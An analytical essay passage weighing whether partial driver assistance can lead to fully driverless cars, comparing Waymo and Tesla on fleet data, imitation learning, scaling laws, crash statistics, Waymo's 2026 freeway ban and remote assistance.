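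Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. They thought pilots might be "an essential intermediate step" before widespread use. Such a pilot is a partial stage, but it can limit where the cars drive and how many there are while the cars still drive themselves, so it doesn't require an assistance product.

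### One problem or two

John Collison, host of *Cheeky Pint*, asked Dolgov how driver assistance and robotaxis would converge, as carmakers worked up through the levels and Waymo expanded from the other side. Dolgov did not believe they would. He saw "fundamentally two different problems", and thought it deceptive to place them on a single spectrum of complexity, because the hardest parts of a driverless system are very different from what an assistance system needs. But he added that some of the work on assistance does help, and although he called the move to driverless "a qualitative jump", he declined to say that nobody could make it. The podcast's summary overstates his view as a belief that supervised cars "will never naturally evolve into robotaxis".

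He did expect the two to converge in some ways. He said that sensors will become simpler and cheaper, that Waymo's latest hardware costs about as much as a fancy assistance system does today, and that people will eventually have the technology in their own cars. The difference he sees is mostly in what it takes to reach the required reliability.

Dolgov's best example was a shortcut in which a developer takes an off-the-shelf AI model trained on images and text and retrains it to produce a path for the car instead of a sentence. Waymo published a version of this, called EMMA, and Dolgov said that it drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions. That may be good enough for an assistance product, but it is orders of magnitude short of the reliability a driverless car needs. Waymo supplements its driving model with other systems, such as a simulator to train it in and a "critic" to judge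 its behaviour.

This supports his claim that assistance is much easier, but it is less clear that assistance and driverless operation are separate problems. He describes the driverless system as also being a learned model that turns sensor data into a path, with a great deal added. An engineer who had built the simple version would have a component of the harder one, or at least would know how to make one.

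The last lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous a "false summit". Waymo argues that only a purpose-built system can safely reach Level 4 maturity, and only after validation on closed courses and experience with no human in the car. When the system alone is responsible, Waymo says, it meets new situations that human supervisors or simulations might unintentionally mask.

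The post offers no comparison to support this. It also has an obvious commercial purpose, since Waymo sells driverless rides and its main American rival is trying the route the post dismisses. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Electrek interpreted several of the lessons as a rebuke to Tesla, though the post never names the company, and was not sure that Waymo was right about this one. Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than anyone else in America, so its account of what its engineers learned from it deserves attention. It has much less experience with driver assistance, because it abandoned its own assistance product after a short trial.

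Even if the lesson is right, a false summit is usually on the way to the real one, and a climber who reaches it has misjudged the remaining distance but is still closer to the top. To show that partial automation cannot lead to full automation, Waymo would need to explain what prevents further progress. The need for driverless experience does not explain this, because a company that begins with driver assistance can also remove the driver later, just as Waymo used safety drivers in its own cars before removing them.

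### What better driving does not supply

The size of the gap shows that assisted systems need to become much more reliable before they can drive without a human, but not that a company can't get there by improving one system. A better argument for Dolgov's claim of a qualitative jump is that a driverless car needs some things that an assistance system doesn't have at all, however well it drives.

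If the power assistance for the brakes fails in an assisted car, the driver can still press hard on the pedal. A driverless car needs a second way to brake and steer, with its own power supply. It also has to detect the failure, determine whether it can continue, and find somewhere safe to stop using whatever still works. At Level 4 on SAE's scale, the car takes over responsibility for handling such failures from the driver, and improving its lane keeping doesn't give it that ability. Some assistance systems have a crude version. A Tesla, for example, slows to a halt if its driver ignores the alarms, but stopping a working car is much easier than stopping one that has lost a sensor or a computer.

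Sensors are more controversial. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and insists that cameras alone are not enough. Low sun can blind a camera but not a lidar, and radar still works in thick fog. Tesla relies on cameras. A second sensor can add several nines of reliability at once. If one sensor misses an obstacle one time in 1,000 and another independently does the same, both will miss it only one time in a million. But if a common cause, such as dirt over both sensors, makes them fail together even once in 20,000 times, the pair will fail roughly that often, and most of the benefit disappears.

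For the same reason, the gain from Waymo's sensors is probably smaller than the multiplication suggests. Dolgov said that all three feed into one system that forms a joint view of the road, rather than into three systems that check one another. Waymo's separate validation layer is closer to an independent check. It tests every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that would break a limit or risk a collision. This layer is also AI-based, so it may share some of the same blind spots.

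A company that sells cars to the public will find it hard to add equipment later. It can update a car's software remotely, but it can't install a second braking system that way. Fortune reported in early 2025 that Tesla's latest driving software worked only on cars with its newer computer, and that owners of cars with the older one would have to wait much longer for an improvement. This makes it less likely that a fleet of assisted cars will become driverless overnight, though a company can still design a new vehicle for driverless use and carry over whatever software it can.

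The most serious reply to Dolgov is that learned systems can improve enormously without a change of design. If the distance between failures doubles every six months, a factor of 85,000 takes a little over eight years, and the factor of 1,200 from Tesla's highway figure takes about five. Musk has claimed exponential improvement for Tesla's software, though Fortune reports that Electrek called his praise misleading. Waymo also offers some support. Its August post reports that fewer, larger models work better than many specialised ones, and that they follow the same scaling laws as language models, improving predictably with more data and computing power. Dolgov said that the models' growing abilities had surprised him. In one case, a car slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The engineers found that its lidar had picked up a faint reflection of the person's feet from under the bus,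 and that the model had learned to use it.

That example supports both sides. A general model detected the hidden pedestrian without a purpose-built detector, but it could do so only because the car's lidar had picked up the pedestrian's feet. Training can teach a system to use weak evidence only if a sensor has collected it. The exponential trend also assumes that the methods that fix common failures will fix rare ones, and a trend that has held for three nines of reliability may flatten before the sixth.

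Waymo's history also weakens the contrast. Its first driverless service, which opened in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler in 2020, ran on its fourth generation of technology. The fifth generation, which Waymo took to the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, had new hardware and made AI the backbone of the software. Dolgov called this "the big discontinuous jump". So a company that started with driverless cars also had to replace much of what it had built. If having to rebuild proved that starting with assistance was a mistake, it would also prove that starting with driverless minivans in Chandler was a mistake, which nobody at Waymo seems to believe.

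The argument about reliability counts against the claim that a company must sell a partial product first. If backup brakes, safe stops and validation are among the hardest parts of a driverless car, and an assistance product doesn't need them, then a company won't learn to build them by selling one. The argument is weaker against the claim that a partial stage saves time, since cameras, driving models and experienced engineers can all carry over. Miles can carry over too. Reaching the last few nines of reliability requires a very large number of them, and customers drive them for free, but with a person there to catch the failures.

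## What data from supervised driving can and cannot teach

Customers who use a carmaker's assisted cars generate data from millions of people's trips on ordinary roads, which no test programme could afford to collect. "It's like living millions of lives simultaneously," Musk said of training on Tesla's fleet when he presented the company's robotaxi in October 2024. Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, which quotes the speech, argued that Waymo could not match this scale. Scale is the strongest technical case for a partial stage, because the ability to handle rare situations is much of what separates driverless cars from assisted ones, and a big fleet encounters those situations often.

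Tesla's American cars drive over 30 billion miles a year, according to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, so they would encounter a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about 300 times a year. Waymo's cars, at four million driverless miles a week, would encounter it about twice a year. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller puts Waymo's total in 2019 at about 10 million miles and Tesla's at over a billion. By then, Tesla's cars had probably encountered the situation about ten times, and Waymo's never.

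### How a fleet trains a model

Cars can't upload everything their cameras capture. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* describes a dataset of one million ten-second videos that took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes per clip. Tesla's engineers therefore wrote 221 triggers, which are small programs that run in customers' cars and look for scenes worth keeping. A trigger might respond when another car cuts in. Drivers also mark scenes by taking over from the system, which probably means they disliked what it was doing.

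Engineers can also collect specific kinds of data from the fleet. Tesla once had its cars collect images of possible stop signs, including uncertain detections, because real signs come in odd shapes and places and are often obscured by trees. The cars sent back about 10,000 images, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020). People then label the clips with the help of neural networks too large to run in a car. Some clips need no labelling because the recording already shows what happened next, such as a car cutting in.

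The engineers train a new model on the enlarged dataset and send it to cars in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions but controls nothing. *Sure about that?*, a post on a Tesla owners' forum, paraphrases an example from a talk Karpathy gave in 2019, in which the model predicts that a car on the right is about to cut in and a program checks about three seconds later whether it did. The engineers use wrong predictions to test the next version and to decide what data to collect more of. Tesla repeated this process seven times before it released the camera-only Autopilot that Karpathy presented in 2021.

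One million ten-second clips add up to less than 2,800 hours. A hundred test cars could record that much in a little over a day, but they could not have found the same scenes. The fleet's main contribution was therefore finding examples rather than supplying a large volume of video. But a trigger finds only what somebody thought to look for. Dynamically Typed suggested that the 222nd trigger might be for a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, a scene few engineers would think of before a car had met one.

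Tesla uses paid test driving as well as data from its customers' cars. In a podcast interview that Stratechery quotes, Karpathy said that the company drives cars fitted with lidar and other expensive sensors, and uses their recordings to train models that need only cameras.

### What an intervention shows

A driver who takes over may have prevented a crash, or she may have wanted a different lane, lost patience with a hesitant car or decided to stop for coffee. Once she has the wheel, the recording no longer shows what the system would have done. Engineers have to simulate the next few seconds to find out whether it would have hit something, and the answer is only as good as the simulation. Tesla has a similar problem when it counts crashes. It attributes a collision to its driving system if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, because the driver may have taken over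 just before impact.

A driver's failure to intervene is harder to detect than an unnecessary intervention. If a car passes too close to a cyclist without hitting him while its driver is reading a message, she doesn't intervene, and the mile looks error-free in the data. Drivers tend to pay less attention as they get used to the system, so the absence of interventions may become less informative just as the remaining errors become rare enough to need careful labelling. Professional test drivers at least have instructions about when to take over, and an engineer can ask them afterwards why they did.

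### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simplest way to use recordings of people driving is to train a model to copy what they did, which is called imitation learning. But good drivers seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. A model that drifts half a metre towards the kerb is in a position that its training barely covered. This makes it more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the situations in its training data.

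Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a task, and let ε be the probability that the model departs from the expert in a situation of the kind the expert meets. Suppose that after its first mistake the model never recovers and gets every later decision wrong. A first mistake at decision *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular decision is at most ε, so the expected total is at most

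ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's general bound, *T*²ε, grows in the same way.

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take 100 seconds. If ε is one in 10,000, a model that recovers immediately from each mistake makes 0.1 mistakes on average in that time, and one that never recovers makes about 50. Over 200 seconds, the averages are 0.2 and nearly 200.

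Mistakes in real driving usually do less harm than this, because a car that has drifted a little can steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how much that helps. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes every decision after it. If ε is measured in the situations that the model itself gets into, the extra loss is at most *uT*ε. So when mistakes can be corrected quickly, doubling the length of the task only doubles this limit.

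To achieve a low ε in those situations, the model has to train on them. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reaches. Her answers go into the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. They tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert showing how to steer.

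DAgger offers a good theoretical reason to prefer supervised driving to recordings of manual driving. When an assisted car drifts and its driver corrects it, the correction shows how to recover from the car's own mistake. A billion miles of competent manual driving may contain very few such examples. However, a customer labels only the moments when she takes over, whereas DAgger's expert labels every situation, and a careful customer takes over before the car gets into serious trouble. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, consulting an expert in this way does no better than plain imitation. The proof uses tasks constructed so that errors must compound, and most roads are not like that. Under the theory, the expert does not have to be a customer, and a safety driver's corrections serve just as well.

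### Training in a world that reacts

Shadow mode works well for testing predictions about other people, because whether the car on the right cuts in doesn't depend on what the silent model expected. It works much less well for testing what the model itself would do. Suppose the model would have pulled out into a gap in the traffic, but the human driver waited. The recording shows how the oncoming driver behaved when nobody pulled out, so it cannot show whether she would have braked. From then on, the model is also receiving images of a scene it would no longer have been in. Waymo describes the same problem with replaying recorded drives in a simulator, which it compares to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to what you do.

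Waymo's answer is a simulator in which the other road users react. Dolgov described the whole arrangement to Cheeky Pint. It begins with a foundation model, a large general model of how the physical world works and what good driving is. Waymo specialises this into three models:

- The driver chooses what the car does.
- The simulator generates streets and the behaviour of the people on them.
- The critic finds interesting events and judges whether the driving was good.

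All three are too big for everyday use, so each trains a smaller, faster version of itself, and only the small driver goes into the car.

Dolgov said that watching other people drive and copying Waymo's own human drivers had proved "not enough". Waymo therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which the driving model tries actions in the simulator and the critic's judgements serve as rewards and penalties. This directly addresses Ross and Bagnell's problem, because the model makes its own mistakes and can practise recovering from them thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulation also gets more use out of each rare event. In an example from Waymo (2026), the simulation first follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then continues with generated camera and lidar images.

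In a second loop, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the critic flags poor driving in the company's driverless trips, and software generates better alternatives to train the driving model. The simulator then tests the new version before Waymo releases it. Waymo says that it used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but that it now has far more miles of driverless driving.

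A simulator that has learned how people behave mostly from ordinary traffic may be wrong about how they behave in an emergency, and the driver will then learn from unrealistic behaviour. Waymo describes its critic as a safeguard against the driver evaluating itself, but the driver, simulator and critic all derive from the same foundation model and may share its weaknesses. Real driving is therefore necessary as a check, which Waymo accepts.

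### Does end-to-end learning need a fleet?

The value of a customer fleet also depends on how much a system has to learn from examples. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Engineers don't give the network a list of cars, lanes and signs, so it has to learn everything relevant from its data. Stratechery defends this approach with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods which build in human knowledge. It adds that such methods also need ever more data, and that Tesla's fleet can supply it.

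In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo has a commercial interest here too, and Axios pointed out that advances in AI could still prove it wrong.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Dolgov considers Waymo's system end-to-end as well, in the sense that training adjusts all its parts together for the final task of driving. Waymo adds an explicit description of objects, lanes and signs, partly because simulating the positions of a hundred cars takes far less computation than generating every pixel a camera would record. Tesla has built simulations that produce artificial sensor data, and its version 14.3 software includes an upgraded reinforcement learning stage for rare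 cases, according to ByteByteGo. Tesla would have little reason to do this if copying the fleet's drivers were enough.

### How much more data is worth

A hundredfold advantage in data would be decisive if models improved in proportion to the data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how Waymo's models for predicting where road users will go and planning the car's own path improved with more data. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all from demonstrations by safety drivers, with no semi-autonomous or driverless miles. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using seven different amounts of computation.

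Prediction error fell steadily as computing power grew, roughly along a power law, as it does for language models. For a given amount of computing power *C*, the best number of parameters *N* and the best number of training examples *D* grew as

*N* ∝ *C*⁰·⁶³ and *D* ∝ *C*⁰·⁴⁴

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. If the relation between computing power and examples holds at larger scales, a developer with a hundred times the data would need 100^(1/0.44), or about 35,000 times, the computing power to use it all efficiently. This estimate is rough, because the study varied computing power by little more than a factor of a hundred, but it suggests that a company can have far more driving data than it can use efficiently.

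The study also gives a reason to collect more data. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The researchers thought this might be because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the unusual parts. They cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving and found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data. Adding rare scenarios brought especially large gains, which fits Tesla's experience that a fleet is most useful for finding particular scenes.

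Models that predicted better also drove better in simulation, a link that earlier studies had often failed to find. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs varied only the scale. However, their test was fairly easy, because each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds, or 300 decisions, which leaves little time for errors to compound. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the score partly measures resemblance to a person. The curves also fitted the data better with a constant added, which would mean that error levels off above zero. The researchers suspect that the remaining error comes mostly from their limited dataset and simplified description of each scene.

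In their last experiment, they trained models on the movements of other road users and left out the Waymo car's own. These models could still predict how the Waymo car would drive, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. A company without customers can therefore still learn from human drivers by observing them from its test cars. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, though, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

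### Which miles can replace which

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven as far without a human driver as Tesla's American fleet now drives in a little over three days. This comparison is nearly meaningless as a measure of progress, because the two fleets' miles provide different kinds of data.

| Source of miles | Amount | Who is in control | What the miles leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
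| Tesla's American fleet | Over 30 billion a year | Almost always a customer, or the car with a customer responsible | What the car would have done alone |
| Waymo's rider-only trips | 271.3 million in total | The car | Places where Waymo doesn't yet carry passengers |
| Safety-driver demonstrations in Waymo's 2025 study | 5.6 million | An employee | Recovery from the software's own mistakes |
| Waymo's simulator | Tens of billions | The software | Behaviour that the simulator gets wrong |

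A supervised mile without a crash shows that the car and its driver avoided one together, so no number of such miles can establish how often the car would fail without the driver. Many of Tesla's miles don't involve assistance at all. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla cars with self-driving hardware had covered 780 million miles, with Autopilot on for only about 100 million of them. Tesla and Waymo have each described the kind of data they had most of as irreplaceable. Tesla's Sterling Anderson said in the Fortune report that there was "no substitute for empirical real world data", and nine years later Waymo wrote that there was no substitute for driverless experience.

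Waymo's history suggests that paid drivers and simulation can provide enough experience to start a driverless service. Waymo opened its service in Chandler in 2020 with about a hundredth of Tesla's miles. Musk had forecast in 2019 that there would be a million self-driving Teslas by the middle of 2020, but according to Miller, this was still unfulfilled in late 2025. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of data, since Waymo also had lidar, detailed maps and only one quiet suburb to master. It does show that a developer can reach driverless operation in a limited area without a customer fleet, and then gain further experience from its own driverless cars.

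A customer fleet is harder to replace when a company wants to operate everywhere. Dolgov said Waymo still has to collect data and adapt its system before it can carry passengers in London or Tokyo, whereas a carmaker with customers there already has cars on those streets. Simulation can turn one strange event into thousands of variations, but someone has to encounter or imagine that event first, and a fleet that drives 30 billion miles a year will encounter events that nobody would imagine.

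Most of that benefit comes from having cameras and computers in many cars, which does not require selling driver assistance. A carmaker could collect images of unusual stop signs and test its software's predictions, without acting on them, in cars that people drive entirely by hand. It would lose customers' corrections of the system's mistakes, though safety drivers can supply a smaller number of corrections with better labels. It might also struggle to persuade anyone to pay for the equipment.

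## Waymo: driverless cars without a driver-assistance product

Waymo never had a fleet of customers' cars to learn from. It began in 2009 as a Google project, dropped its freeway assistant after the trial with employees, and then developed only cars that would drive themselves. It still kept people at the wheel for years, removing them one kind of road at a time, and in November 2026 it had to put them back on freeways.

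### From safety drivers to public rides

At first Waymo did all its testing with safety drivers. When the software made a mistake, the driver stepped in and wrote down what had happened, and engineers used these near misses to improve the system, according to Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers*. But Coren (2018) reported in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that a Waymo minivan crashed in June 2018 after its safety driver fell asleep and accidentally switched the software off.

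Safety drivers also become worse value for money as the software improves. If it makes a mistake every 50 miles, a driver may catch several in a day. If it makes one every 5,000 miles, the company pays for weeks of driving to find one mistake. Understanding AI argues that Waymo could not have afforded to keep using safety drivers until its software was provably safer than a person, so it had to remove them on weaker evidence than crash statistics. Waymo says it releases software only after making a "safety case", a formal argument, based on test results, that the risk is not unreasonable. Its collision-avoidance tests compare the car with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard.

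Waymo first tested cars with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). In October 2018, California issued Waymo the state's first permit for such tests, after almost ten years of supervised testing there. The permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night, but only within a marked area. Waymo also had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police and monitor the cars at all times.

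The taxi service that Waymo opened around Phoenix in December 2018 was a disappointment. Most rides still had a safety driver, and Waymo chose the passengers. A few months earlier the journalist Amir Efrati had reported that the vans struggled with merging and with left turns across traffic. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service without drivers to the general public, on suburban streets that Dolgov described to Cheeky Pint as a "medium, low-complexity" domain. Joel Johnson, a student who filmed dozens of his rides, recorded some of the progress in between. That October his car waited for a crowd to clear in a Costco car park, and he noted that in July 2019 it would have given up completely.

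Waymo began commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, using its fifth-generation system, developed with data from across the United States. Its taxis still avoided freeways. By then it had some evidence of safety from driverless operation. Over its first seven million driverless miles, its cars had injury crashes about a quarter as often as comparable human drivers.

But San Francisco exposed a problem that those figures did not cover. Cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise, too cautious to move, blocked narrow streets, got in the way of firefighters and parked in front of fire stations. Understanding AI points out that this became a concern only after the safety drivers had left, because a safety driver would have taken over once a car had sat still for a few seconds. This is the best available support for Waymo's claim that human supervision can hide failures. Waymo responded by training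 thousands of emergency workers, letting them drive its cars out of the way, and letting city officials close off areas around an emergency. Firefighters' complaints then fell, though partly because Cruise had left the streets.

Waymo has expanded much faster since. Dolgov said that it took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying public passengers in four cities, and that it opened four more in one day early in 2026. In October 2026 it announced almost 250 square miles of new territory across five cities (Waymo, 2026). By November it was operating in 13 areas according to CNN, or 15 according to Motor1. Dolgov had also planned to start in London and Tokyo in 2026.

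### The crash record

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 come from five metropolitan areas. Its comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

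These are the rates for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its cars crash only slightly less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but people crash more than three times as often in San Francisco, so Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers is much larger there. A study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The overall reduction is still about the same after Waymo's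 move into much harder cities.

Most of the difference comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48% (88 against 169). In some of these, another driver presumably hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, but journals have peer-reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said that the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions and that Waymo took care to compare like with like. Waymo chose to print her comment in its June update, *From the road* (2026), so it isn't an independent review.

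One objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest models.

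The allowance for unreported crashes matters more. Without it, the human injury rate would fall to about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall to 74%. Waymo does not apply the allowance to serious injuries, where it claims its biggest advantage. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, even though driving late at night is riskier. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, which are generally safer per mile than city streets, so any freeway miles in Waymo's total would make it look safer by comparison. None of these factors comes close to explaining a gap this large.

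Waymo overstates the evidence, though, when it calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injury. It calculated the 841 by subtracting its own crashes from an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had, so the true number could be lower.

A more important limitation is that the comparison counts only crashes. It leaves out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus, or through a group of road workers without hitting anyone.

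### The freeway ban

Waymo tested on freeways with safety drivers for more than a decade. It began driverless freeway tests around Phoenix in January 2024 and opened driverless freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Very little happens most of the time, but the rare events occur at high speed. A car that can't handle a situation on a city street can stop and request help, but stopping is dangerous on a freeway at 70 mph.

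Five months later, in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones. On May 18 seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger told CBS that his car sped up as it approached the lights and construction signs, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to the recall notice, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

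Freeway rides resumed in July, but the fix had not worked well enough. Waymo later reported eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On November 5 three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it went viral.

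On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It filed another recall on November 19 while still working on a remedy. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

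Waymo said that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. They therefore would not have affected the crash comparison, but the regulator had good reason to act before a car hit a road worker. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the regulator's action, telling The New York Times that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

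These incidents also bear on the argument about nines, because making a car very reliable would be easier if engineers could permanently fix each rare failure they found. Waymo knew about the construction zone problem in April and still had it in November. NHTSA is investigating a similar problem with school buses. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations came after Waymo updated its software late in 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights.

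It isn't clear why a decade of supervised freeway driving did not prepare the system better. Closed lanes may have been too rare, or safety drivers may have taken over before the car could make a mistake. Waymo has now gone back to testing on freeways with trained employees at the wheel.

### What the remote staff do

Some critics doubt that Waymo's cars are driverless even on city streets, because people in remote centres help them. In uncertain situations, a car can send these people a question or request a suggested path. At the scene of an emergency, one car sent questions about whether a fire engine was blocking all the lanes and whether the road was closed. In another case, an operator suggested squeezing to the right so that an oncoming lorry could pass. Waymo says that the staff do not steer, brake or accelerate, that they don't continuously monitor the cars, and that a car can reject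 their advice. The one exception is a US team that handles crashes and other incidents and can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars request help from remote agents. In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But staffing figures limit how much help the agents could be giving. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, which is less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they were never idle. That is enough time to answer a quick question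 on every ride, but not to watch the road throughout.

Markey's report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, called for treating the partnership between human and machine as normal. Whether this partnership counts as partial automation depends on who has to notice that something is wrong. Waymo's agents wait for the car to request help, so nobody is responsible for catching its errors as they happen, which makes the system fully automated. This arrangement also means that the agents can't help with mistakes the car doesn't detect, such as failing to recognise a construction zone.

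Waymo still depends on these agents. When a power cut hit San Francisco, many of its cars stood still in busy streets, probably because too many needed help at once. The agents can also make mistakes. In a case that the NTSB investigated, an agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car, which could have rejected it, passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Driverless cars may need less remote help over time. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that its cars got better at handling one kind of problem, but because these figures are shares, the total number of interactions may not have fallen. Motional also uses the paths its staff approve as training data, so a company can keep learning from human corrections after removing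 the driver.

### Cruise and the mining trucks

General Motors' Cruise also built robotaxis directly, and its attempt failed. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The state said Cruise had lied about the crash footage, according to a headline in The Drive that *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites. Cruise disputed this but stopped its driverless cars everywhere, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

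A driverless car must decide for itself whether to pull over after a crash, while an assisted car can leave that to its driver. Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Selling an assistance product would probably not have taught the company to avoid this, since a human driver would have made the decision. But Cruise's failure does show that going straight to driverless cars is a fragile business. A carmaker can keep selling driver assistance through years of crash investigations because the driver is legally responsible, whereas a robotaxi company can lose its whole service when it loses a regulator's trust.

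Mining companies avoided most of these difficulties by starting on sites closed to the public. In 2008, twelve years before Waymo's public service, the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into commercial use at a copper mine in Chile, and the mining company Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia. The trucks weigh hundreds of tons, but they follow mapped routes on private land. The mine can control who enters, train everyone who works near the trucks and fit tracking equipment to other vehicles, whereas a city has no such control over its pedestrians. The mines suggest that restricting where vehicles operate can substitute for many years of technical progress, as long as the work there is valuable enough.

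### What follows for the three versions of the claim

Waymo is a clear counterexample to the product version of the claim. It has carried the public without a driver since 2020 and has never sold a driver-assistance system. A defender could still say that Waymo depended on other companies' products, and Dolgov's account of its sensors gives this some support. He said that radar was once bulky and expensive, and that a decent unit now costs tens of dollars because carmakers began putting radar in ordinary cars. Driver assistance was a main reason they did so. But Waymo opened in Chandler with an older generation of much more expensive hardware, so cheap parts do more to explain how it can expand than how it was able to start.

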